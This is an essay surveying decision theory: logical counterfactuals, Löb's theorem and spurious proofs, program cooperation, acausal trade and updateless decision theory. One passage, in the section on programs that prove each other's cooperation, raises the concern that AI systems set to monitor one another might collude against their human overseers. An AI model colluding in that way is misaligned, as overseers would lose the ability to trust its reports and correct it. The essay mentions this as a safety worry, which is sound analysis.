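Mitchell Porter thinks that everyone can tell from experience that time passes, and that people who call time an illusion have mistaken a static mathematical description of the world for the world itself. He had not worked through TDT or UDT in detail, but he thought it very unlikely that either theory depends on denying that time passes, and he proposed restating them without that denial.

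Porter had in mind theories like Julian Barbour's, in which the universe consists of a timeless quantum wavefunction over possible arrangements of things. He pointed out that one can use a formula of David Bohm's to construct histories from such a wavefunction, so even someone who accepts this kind of physics doesn't have to give up time. He preferred a physics in which change is basic.

He seems to be right about the decision theories, at least if the agent is an instance. Suppose that only the present exists and that the copy made its choice yesterday. The function still returns the same value, the agent still deliberates today, and the formulas for EDT, CDT and FDT still give the same results, because none of them has a term for whether past events are real. Yudkowsky discusses the tenseless view mainly to answer fatalists, and his argument from the two calculators works equally well if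 time flows.

One reply to Porter was that TDT doesn't deny the reality of time, and says only that a decision shouldn't vary with when someone considers it. The first claim is correct, but the second describes UDT better than TDT, since a follower of TDT may change her decision if she learns something overnight.

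## Supposing a different output, and logical correlation between agents

Each of Carlsmith's copies can get a million dollars by reasoning its way to cooperation. To see that cooperating is worthwhile, a copy has to compare what would happen if its decision function returned "cooperate" with what would happen if the function returned "defect". The function returns only one of these for a given input, so supposing that it returns the other is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54, which is logically impossible. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual, and an agent can't use FDT to choose an action without one.

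*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) considers a good decision procedure f that returns b for problem x. The agent can discover that b is best only by asking what would happen if f(x) = c, even though this is false. Randomizing doesn't help, because a procedure that tells her to toss a coin will tell her to toss it every time she faces that problem. Topper hopes that one can work out the implications of f(x) = c anyway, since any good procedure must do so somehow.

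Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding this problem by having the agent ask, "What if I used a different decision function?" People could use different functions, so this supposition doesn't seem impossible. But Newcomb's predictor forecast the output of the function the agent actually uses. For the forecast to match her act, she would have to suppose that the predictor had treated her actual function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

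### The $5 and $10 problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how an agent that understands itself can fail at a very easy choice. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it wants only money. If it is certain that it will take the $10, it can't use conditional probabilities to evaluate taking the $5, because taking the $5 has probability zero.

An agent that reasons with proofs can choose the smaller of two payouts. Suppose the agent is a program with access to its own source code and that of its universe, which pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none before its time runs out, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

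This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Then, for any statement P,

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that P is true if the system proves P, then it can prove P. This is surprising because we would like the system to be able to prove that conditional for every statement P, but it can do so only for statements it can already prove.

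Now let P be "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true too.
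5. So if P has a proof, P is true.
6. The agent's own formal system can prove step 5. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof.
7. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Every statement in this argument is correct. "If the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and "if the agent takes $10, it gets a million" is true for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant call the argument a spurious proof. Thinking for longer won't help the agent, because its own choice makes the misleading statement true.

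They admit that their agent is slightly rigged, since it takes the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would act on the first proof it found about both options. In this tiny universe it would take the $10, because the shortest proofs derive the payoffs directly from the code. But if someone rewrote the universe's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the shortest proof could be a spurious one that bypasses the code.

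According to a comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, the agent goes wrong because its designers used the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if". This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't provide a definition of the second "if". People have no trouble taking the $10, so Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something that nobody yet understands well enough to write down.

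### Keeping the agent unsure of itself

One response is to keep the agent uncertain about what it will do. Even an agent that knows its source code perfectly can't be certain that its hardware will work. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a little uncertainty often isn't enough. If the agent is 95 percent sure that it faces the $5 and $10 problem, the spurious proof can still work when the agent reasons about the case where it does face the problem.

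The unlikely cases may also be a poor guide. Suppose an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would then be insane. If it always goes left for that reason, it does so without having learned anything about the path on the right.

A more active approach is to have the agent try every act occasionally. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that takes each act with some small probability, so it can learn about acts it normally avoids from the times simpler versions of itself tried them. The agent must not be able to predict when it will experiment, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the rest. The counterpart for agents that use proofs is the chicken rule, which makes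 an agent take any act it can prove it won't take.

But experiments can give the wrong answer when somebody else can predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her source code. If she steals rarely and at random, the interviewer may not foresee it and she may go unpunished, so she learns that stealing benefits her. If she normally stole, the interviewer wouldn't hire her. Random experiments that Newcomb's predictor can't foresee would likewise teach an agent to take both boxes, as in the causal theorist's reply to Yudkowsky's test. Experimenting thus tends to teach an agent what its acts cause, which isn't what it needs to know to follow FDT.

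### Impossible worlds

Philosophers usually evaluate "if A had happened, B would have happened" by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. A logical counterfactual supposes something that holds in no possible world, so one might try to extend the method to impossible worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares are encouraged that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They would like an operator, written *true*, that takes any sentence and adjusts the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario in which the sentence holds, but they say it isn't clear how to define one.

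In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) tried to imagine the world most like ours in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he arrived at a world with no atoms and nothing of value. But an agent comparing two outputs needs to imagine a world that differs from ours only in her act, the forecast and their consequences.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks we have no good models for supposing impossible things. Mathematicians do it in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept everything that follows, including absurdities. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, then if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

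He also doubts that the numbers the agent assigns would still be probabilities. When she supposes that her function returns a different output, she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, some of which imply that the function does not return that output. In ordinary probability theory, anything that follows from a certainty is itself certain, so her numbers violate the rules of probability.

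In comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski replies that logical induction, a newer theory, gives well-behaved probabilities to reasoners who are uncertain about some consequences of what they know. This largely meets the objection about probabilities, but he concedes that logical induction has so far produced only a kind of conditional probability, closer in spirit to EDT than to FDT. Another proposal uses the length of proofs to distinguish real consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this using a universe where a certain act yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

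Schwarz's remaining worry is how far the supposition extends. A claim about a mathematical function isn't limited to one time and place. If an agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to her present problem, may she assume that it still gives its actual answers to other problems? If not, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

His example "Procreation" shows that FDT can give strange results even in a single problem. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, there is a significant chance that he would not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children, and his life goes much worse than a CDT follower's.

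A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that the story is inconsistent. If every generation's choice is certain to match the next one's, the man's father must have been miserable for the same reason, and so on back through the family without end. Schwarz replied that he meant the father's choice to match the son's only with some probability. This makes the story consistent, and it seems a fair test of FDT, since the father is as much an instance of the function as Andy's copy was. Defenders of FDT have to say either that the man should have children or that his own existence, which he can observe, doesn't depend on his choice.

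Schwarz wonders why FDT needs impossible suppositions. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility because some possible agents choose A. But if she supposes this only about herself, nothing follows about her twin. If she also supposes it about her twin, she has already decided which other agents change along with her, although FDT was meant to determine that.

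### Interventions on a logical variable

The official formula for FDT avoids defining *true* by having the agent set a variable in a graph, so she needs to know which arrows lead out of that variable.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* adds a node for each agent's policy and considers two programs with identical source code in a prisoner's dilemma. Tampering with the result of compiling the code on one program's machine would change that program's policy but not its twin's. The paper calls the graph for this case physical-causal. If one instead imagines the same code compiling differently everywhere, both policies change, and the paper calls that graph logical-causal. Both graphs are coherent, and a program that can read its own code and its twin's can't tell from the code which graph to use.

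The paper then asks how an agent could learn what she needs to know to apply each theory.

| Theory | What she needs to know | How she could find out |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Which results go with which acts | Watch similar agents make the choice |
| CDT | What follows when an outsider imposes an act | Assign acts at random to similar agents, so that no predictor can foresee them |
| FDT | What would follow if the same code gave a different result everywhere | Nobody has described a method |

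*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* calls this gap FDT's "epistemic problem" and suggests avoiding the need for a theory of logical causality by using a version of EDT that evaluates whole policies. This version seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion. If that is right, the practical case for logical counterfactuals is much weaker than it looks, because one could get nearly all of FDT's advice from ordinary statistics.

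Setting a variable from outside also deals with the $5 and $10 problem. *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent ignore the difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it in advance. One reader agreed that this works here but pointed out that it amounts to a causal intervention, so it might fail on the other problems that logical agents were supposed to solve.

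Demski argues that CDT is in no better position, since it also takes its graph as given. He suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself would more easily learn that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers. It might, but the robot would observe that the two always act alike, which is the evidence EDT uses. He also argued that because physics is mathematical, CDT's suppositions must be mathematical too. A reader answered that one can change the state of a physical model at a given moment and calculate what happens next, and Demski withdrew the argument. CDT therefore keeps an advantage here, except perhaps in cases like Ahmed's bet on the laws of nature, where causal theorists may also need impossible suppositions.

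MacAskill concludes that FDT is more of a "promissory note" than a theory until somebody explains its counterfactuals. Critics were still making this complaint in June 2026, when the essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* described FDT as too underspecified to give real recommendations, but also said that it gives implausible ones. Those charges are in tension, but both could be fair if FDT is clear about exact copies but little else.

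### Which function a machine computes

MacAskill has a deeper objection, which applies even to exact simulations. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it means the opposite, the two calculators compute the same thing in different notations. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which it is "really" doing. So whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's function, and therefore whether FDT recommends taking one box, would depend on an arbitrary choice about how to read symbols.

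One commenter replied that the functions only have to correspond, not be the same. If the agent's output is "two-box" and the simulation's is "deux boîtes", she can consider both changing together to "one-box" and "une boîte". This seems to deal with the calculators, because however we read the minus sign, we can predict one display from the other without knowing whether the calculators compute "the same" function.

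The objection is harder to answer if we can match physical processes to functions too easily. On most accounts of computation, a physical process computes a function if we can map its states onto the steps of the computation, and many such mappings usually exist. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's function under one of them. If so, when the agent supposes that her function has a different output, she would also have to suppose a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

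Demski agrees that a successful account must not have this result. One restriction would be to count a mapping only if it would also have held for other inputs. Given a different problem, a simulation of the agent would still have responded as she would have, whereas a series of economic figures that matched her by chance presumably would not have continued to match. The restriction relies on ordinary physical counterfactuals, which CDT needs too. It would help identify exact simulations but wouldn't settle how to treat agents who resemble each other only roughly.

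Demski also argues that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computations are happening, for example to say whether an animal is suffering. This gives people who hold that view a reason to expect a solution, but it won't persuade people who reject the view, and it doesn't provide the solution.

### Degrees of correlation

Few pairs of agents are exact copies. Suppose that two agents who are only similar play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Let r be the probability that the other agent's choice matches hers, whichever choice she makes. Then

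V(cooperate) = r × 2 + (1 − r) × 0 = 2r

V(defect) = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r

Cooperating is better when 4r is greater than 3, that is, when r exceeds 0.75.

| r | V(cooperate) | V(defect) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold depends on the stakes. With Carlsmith's payoffs it is 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. In Schwarz's version, a prisoner called Twinky and her clone each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Staying silent means fewer expected years for Twinky when r exceeds about 0.71. (Schwarz would have her confess. He adds that if she cared as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, CDT would also recommend silence, so evolution could have produced cooperative creatures without giving them a new decision theory.)

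The condition "whichever choice she makes" matters because a high overall rate of agreement isn't enough to make cooperating better. Suppose that 95 percent of people defect and that everyone decides independently. Two people will then make the same choice about 90 percent of the time, but someone who cooperates will match her partner only 5 percent of the time. Let a be the probability that the other agent cooperates if she does, and b the probability that the other agent cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 2a and defecting is worth 1 + 2b, so cooperating is better only when a − b exceeds 0.5.

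The theories disagree about which parts of that difference count. In EDT, all of it counts. In CDT, a and b are equal when neither agent can affect the other, so defecting is always better by 1. In FDT, only the part that depends on the agent's decision function counts.

Suppose that r is 0.9, so that for EDT the difference is 0.8 and cooperating is ahead by 0.6. Suppose also that the agents' shared reasoning accounts for only 0.3 of that 0.8, and that the rest comes from a drug that made them both impulsive in the same way. For FDT the difference is then 0.3, and defecting is ahead by 0.4. This is how FDT is supposed to distinguish twin cases from lesion cases, but nobody has a general method for dividing up a correlation like this. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies and that its control drops off sharply as the resemblance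 weakens, but they leave open how this would work.

MacAskill develops the point with a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't model anybody's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. He thinks FDT then loses much of its appeal, because people who favour one-boxing don't usually ask how the predictor works. Several readers replied that taking both boxes is right here, since the predictor would have made the same forecast about any Scot, whatever she decided. Neal said much the same about his town of Norwegians and Italians. The reply is reasonable, but it means FDT agrees with CDT about the sort of predictor Neal thought someone could build.

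Demski allows that the correlation with other Scots may be worth something. Suppose 10 percent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it helps explain why they take both boxes. If one of them supposes she decides differently, she may have to suppose the rest of the 10 percent do too. That would change the statistics the predictor relies on, though probably not by enough to change its forecast.

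Partial correlation of this kind might also answer another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a series of cases in which the physical process that fills the box gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Commenters answered that every theory has such switches, just as a traveller will suddenly change hotels when the price of one rises above the price of the other. But the hotels cost almost the same at that point, so little is at stake. If a process either runs the agent's function or doesn't, the value of taking one box could jump by nearly a million dollars. FDT can avoid the jump only if dependence comes in degrees, and the account of how to measure those degrees is still missing.

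### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

Löb's theorem ruins the agent in the $5 and $10 problem, but it can also enable cooperation between programs that aren't copies. Suppose that programs A and B play a prisoner's dilemma and each can read the other's source code. A searches for a proof that B cooperates with it. If A finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. B does the same with respect to A. Provided that both search for long enough,

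A cooperates if and only if □(B cooperates)

B cooperates if and only if □(A cooperates)

This looks like a deadlock, in which each waits for the other. But let P be "A and B both cooperate".

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Then there is a proof that B cooperates. A finds it and cooperates.
3. There is also a proof that A cooperates. B finds it and cooperates.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.
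5. Both programs' formal systems can prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof.
6. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

An unconditional defector cannot exploit either program. If the formal system proves only truths, A will never find a proof that the defector cooperates, so A will defect.

A small change in the rule reverses the result. Suppose that each program cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. Let P be "A and B both defect". If P had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other defects, and would defect. So a proof of P would make P true, and by Löb's theorem P has a proof. Both programs therefore defect, even though the new rule sounds more generous.

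Carlsmith's copies make the same choice because they run the same code, whether or not they know how they work, and they would match just as reliably if that code made them defect. A and B, by contrast, cooperate only because each has examined the other, and they can be written in different programming languages and search for proofs in different orders. A simpler program might cooperate only with programs whose code is identical to its own, but then it would defect if a single variable had a different name.

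This kind of cooperation doesn't require logical counterfactuals either. A cooperates because of what it finds in B's code, which reached A by an ordinary causal route. A programmer who follows CDT could therefore choose to write A, because that would cause B to cooperate. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* raises a practical concern about AI systems, whose code or weights others can copy or read. Some safety proposals have several AI systems police each other and rely on each to report the others. If the systems can reach mutual cooperation, they might collude against the people overseeing them.

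### Trade without contact

Some decision theorists think that agents could cooperate without any contact. In acausal trade, each party does something the other wants because it expects the other, reasoning in a related way, to do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the kind of connection this needs when they introduce subjunctive dependence, though they don't propose acausal trade there. If we found calculators on opposite sides of the universe giving the same answer to the same sum, we might conclude that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Two species might also independently develop and adopt the same decision theory.

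Suppose that no signal can ever pass between two planets. The people on one want there to be more forests, wherever they are, and the people on the other want more music. Each planet could provide what the other wants, losing 1 itself and giving the other a benefit of 2. If both do it, each gains 1. If only one does it, that planet loses 1 and the other gains 2. Adding 1 to every figure gives the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 again, so giving is worthwhile when a − b exceeds 0.5. In general, a − b must exceed the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the gain were a thousand times the loss, a difference of just over 0.001 would be enough. Each planet also has to multiply a − b by the probability that the other one exists.

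To trade, the people who want forests would have to know, or have good reason to believe:

- that beings who want music exist and are able to plant forests;
- that those beings can work out that somebody elsewhere wants forests;
- that those beings would plant forests if, and only if, they expected music in return;
- that their expectation depends on whether the people who want forests do in fact make music.

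The last two conditions are the most doubtful. A and B could satisfy similar conditions because each had the other's code. The planets don't have this, so they would have to work everything out from general considerations, such as how intelligent life tends to evolve. What one planet should expect depends on what the other expects of it, and without the code there is no obvious proof that resolves this circularity. The planets couldn't learn from experience either, because neither would ever find out whether the other had kept the bargain.

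Two agents can share a decision theory without their choices depending on the same output. FDT's formula takes an agent's probabilities, her graph and her observations as inputs, and these would differ greatly between the planets. Similarly, two calculators can use the same arithmetic on different problems, and learning that 6288 + 1048 is 7336 doesn't help us work out 678 × 987. If the people on one planet suppose that FDT returns "don't give" for their inputs, they may have no reason to suppose that it returns "don't give" for anyone else's. This is Schwarz's worry about how far such a supposition extends. They could try to describe both situations abstractly enough to make them the same problem, but nobody has said which descriptions are legitimate.

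It is also unclear whom to trade with. If beings who want forests are possible, so are beings who want fewer forests, and a planet's inhabitants, who can't observe either kind, have to estimate how common each is. Making music for one possible partner could frustrate another.

A causal theorist would refuse to trade even if all of this were known, because music on one planet doesn't cause trees to grow on another. A follower of EDT might trade on weaker grounds than a follower of FDT. The EDT follower would trade if her generosity was evidence of generosity elsewhere, perhaps because similar evolutionary pressures shape intelligent beings everywhere. The FDT follower would treat a correlation that came only from evolution like the one in the smoking lesion problem, and would keep her resources.

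## Whether a choice should depend on when information arrives

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the chooser can't see whether the million is in the box. Gardner's version with the visible number was an exception, and it was awkward for TDT because a follower of TDT takes account of what she sees before she compares her options. Updateless decision theory (UDT) drops that step. Like the bidder who keeps to her $200 limit, a follower of UDT picks the policy that is best according to her initial beliefs and follows it whatever she observes.

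### How UDT works

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an agent as a program, S, that receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory input and returns an output Y. An ordinary agent would use X to revise its probabilities and then compare its options. Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities. It has a list of programs that might be its universe, and it works out how each would run if S returned Y when given X. It then picks the Y with the highest expected utility under those original probabilities. The agent can ignore any universe that never gives S the input X and in which nothing depends on what S would do with X, because that universe runs the same way whatever Y is.

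An updateless agent usually makes the same choices as an updating one. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the agent must state the probability that the next ball drawn will be red. After one red ball is drawn, the best answer is 4/9. An updating agent gets there by revising its beliefs, while an updateless agent says 4/9 because "say 4/9 after one red ball" is part of the policy that scores best on average over all the possible orders of the balls.

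Someone can follow a policy and still respond to new evidence. MacAskill imagined someone who starts out expecting to prefer avocado sandwiches and then finds that she prefers hummus. He thought a theory that judges choices by her starting beliefs would have her eat avocado. As Demski replied in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer.

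Updating and UDT lead to different choices when an agent's response to one observation affects a universe in which she never makes that observation, usually because somebody there has predicted her response.

In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy before looking at its input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule as a formula. Let f be a policy, E a possible history of the world, U(E) its utility, and M(f, E) the probability of E if the agent implements f. Then

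EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the policy f with the highest value and returns f(X). To see why the revision matters, suppose that two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, one with a red lamp and one with a green lamp, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. If the copy with the red lamp considers only what to do when it sees red, it may have no reason to prefer either button. If both copies follow the policy "left for red, right for green", they win the prize.

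All of this takes place in time, since the agent works out its policy on some date and follows it then or later.

A follower of UDT also doesn't need to have promised anything. She acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, even if she never had the chance. A promise can give even a follower of CDT a reason to keep it, because it changes the situation, for instance by putting a deposit or a friendship at risk.

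### Three cases

Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in one box if and only if it forecasts that the chooser will take only that box *when she sees that it is full*. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the chooser sees the million in the box.

Taking one box now gets her $1,000,000 and taking both gets her $1,001,000. Under CDT she takes both. The same is true under EDT, because her choice can't be evidence about something she can already see. But a follower of UDT compares policies from before she looked:

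| If she sees the million, she takes | If she sees an empty box, she takes | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| One box | Both | $990,010 |
| Both | One box | $10,010 |
| Both | Both | $11,000 |

The second policy is best, so she leaves the $1,000 behind. FDT gives the same answer, because when Fiona imagines her function returning "both" for a full box, she concludes that the box would probably have been empty.

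Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver can't enforce this but can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safe in the city, paying gains her nothing, so followers of CDT and EDT refuse. If they know in advance that they will refuse, they can't honestly say that they will pay, and the driver almost always leaves them behind. On average a policy of paying costs

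0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990

and a policy of refusing costs 0.99 × 1,000,000, or $990,000. The difference is $979,010, exactly the difference between the second and fourth policies in the table above. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure, although many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. They suggest that people may pay because they don't want to betray someone who saved their life. That is a good reason to pay, but it is a moral one, and a wholly selfish hitchhiker wouldn't have it.

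The hardest case is *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posted in March 2009. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were going to pay on tails. You knew nothing about any of this until the coin had landed. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

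0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying just loses you $100. Nesov closes the obvious loopholes. You will never meet Omega again, and the coin is deterministic, so there is no other branch of reality in which a version of you collects the $10,000.

| Theory | Transparent boxes, million visible | Hitchhiker, safe in the city | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
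|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Take both | Refuse | Refuse |
| TDT | Take both, on a strict reading | Refuse, on a strict reading | Refuse |
| FDT | Take one | Pay | Pay |
| UDT | Take one | Pay | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares work out what CDT, EDT and FDT recommend in the first two problems. LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* confirms that followers of CDT and EDT refuse Omega, though they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. FDT's answer to Omega follows from its formula, which does not condition on the observation.

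The row for TDT is the least certain, because the 2010 paper has no formal rule to check. On a strict reading, a follower of TDT treats her safe arrival as given, so paying only costs her money. On a looser reading, she could ask what the driver would have done if her computation had returned "refuse", and would then pay. But she would be setting aside something she already knows, which is how FDT differs from TDT.

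### Arguments for keeping to the policy

Followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to take only one transparent box if someone warned them early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if you had. They also think a good theory should recommend its own use. CDT recommends that its followers stop using it for future problems of this kind but keep using it against any predictor that has already examined them.

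Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this. An example from Parfit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), makes their position easier to understand. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational and begins telling the robber to go ahead, so the threat no longer works. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make his ravings rational. A causal theorist can likewise say that it may be worth becoming someone who leaves $1,000 in a box, even though leaving it is a mistake.

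Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, much as Ahmed's reasoning implies that she should refuse a free genetic test. Their clearest example is a blackmail letter. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out the truth and sends her a letter if and only if one of these is true:

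- she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- she has termites and won't pay.

Under EDT she pays, because payment would prove that the house is sound. But paying doesn't affect whether it has termites. Judged before the letter comes, a policy of paying costs her $1,000 whenever the house is sound, while a policy of refusing costs her nothing. Under CDT, FDT and UDT she refuses. UDT therefore favours giving money to a predictor only when the policy of doing so benefits the agent.

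Their main argument is that followers of FDT end up with more money. They think it would be strange if CDT were correct, because parents would then have a reason to hide CDT textbooks from a beloved daughter, who would do better by following FDT. Schwarz replies that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do it end up poorer. In his "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if it thinks the chooser would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers then do better, and Schwarz says nobody knows which problem is more common.

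Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair because the payoff depends on what someone would do in a different problem. MacAskill objects that they can't define which problems are fair. UDT doesn't need that definition, because it weighs problems by how likely they are. For example, a reader of Nesov's post imagined another being, "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If p is the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p that of meeting Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and one of refusing is worth $10,000p. Paying is better only when p is below about 0.33.

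Demski claims that UDT achieves the highest expected utility *by its own starting beliefs*, which is more careful than claiming that its followers get rich. His claim is true in simple games, but almost by definition. A critic can still ask why those beliefs should govern an agent who has since learned more.

A symmetrical version of the mugging is harder for the critic to answer. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards gives $10,000 to anyone who paid and would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who always pays makes $9,900 on either result, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. A causal theorist will still refuse for the two-boxer's reason, which is that what she would have done on the other result is already settled when Omega asks. But this version shows that the case for paying doesn't always require someone to accept a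 loss in the actual world for the sake of a gain in an imaginary one.

### Resolute choice

Philosophers were discussing similar policies well before 2009. In a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would receive the money by morning and keep it whether or not you drink. But if you know you will have no reason to drink when the time comes, it is hard to see how you can intend to.

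Edward McClennen and David Gauthier thought that you should drink. On their view, a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves her concerns, even when a different act would serve them better. This sometimes means being resolute, or sticking to a plan that she did well to adopt. Gauthier had already defended "constrained maximization" in ethics. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them.

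Many philosophers find it absurd to drink the toxin when the money is already in the bank. Michael Bratman, who also thinks plans can give us reasons, adds that a planner should consider how she will see things once she has carried out the plan. Drinking the toxin looks like a bad idea by that test, since by the evening she will be ill and no richer for having drunk it.

A resolute hitchhiker would pay the driver because, when she accepted the lift, she sincerely planned to pay. In the mugging, however, you had no plan because you had never heard of Omega's game, so being resolute gives you no reason to hand over $100. UDT extends resoluteness from plans people have made to plans they would have made.

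*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an essay from July 2026, tries to close this gap with a single general promise. You resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, including in situations you haven't thought of. When Omega appears, you pay out of loyalty to your past self. The essay presents this as a way to get FDT's recommendations without claiming that anyone controls the past or that handing over the money is rational in itself.

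This is the most approachable defence of updateless behaviour, and it clearly involves no atemporal action, since you make the promise on a particular day. But it justifies less than UDT does. It gives someone who never made the promise no reason to pay, and the promise can't have influenced a predictor that examined you before you made it. (The essay answers that hardly anyone has faced a predictor detailed enough for this to matter.) It also doesn't explain why you should keep the promise when doing so would leave you much worse off.

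### The bomb

MacAskill devised a case with extreme stakes. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if and only if she forecast that you would take Right. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. In a note, she wrote that she had forecast Right.

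According to MacAskill, FDT implies that you should take Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb, and you would have saved $100. He thinks this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that if you know exactly what each option will get you, you should choose the one that gets you most.

The original story is ambiguous about what the predictor forecast. One commenter pointed out that if she simulated you seeing an empty box, UDT lets you take Left when the box is empty and Right when you see a bomb, which is clearly sensible. If she simulated you seeing a bomb, you might be the simulation, so you don't know exactly what each option will get you. The July 2026 essay removes both problems by leaving out the simulation and specifying that the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb,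 which makes the case against UDT as strong as MacAskill intended.

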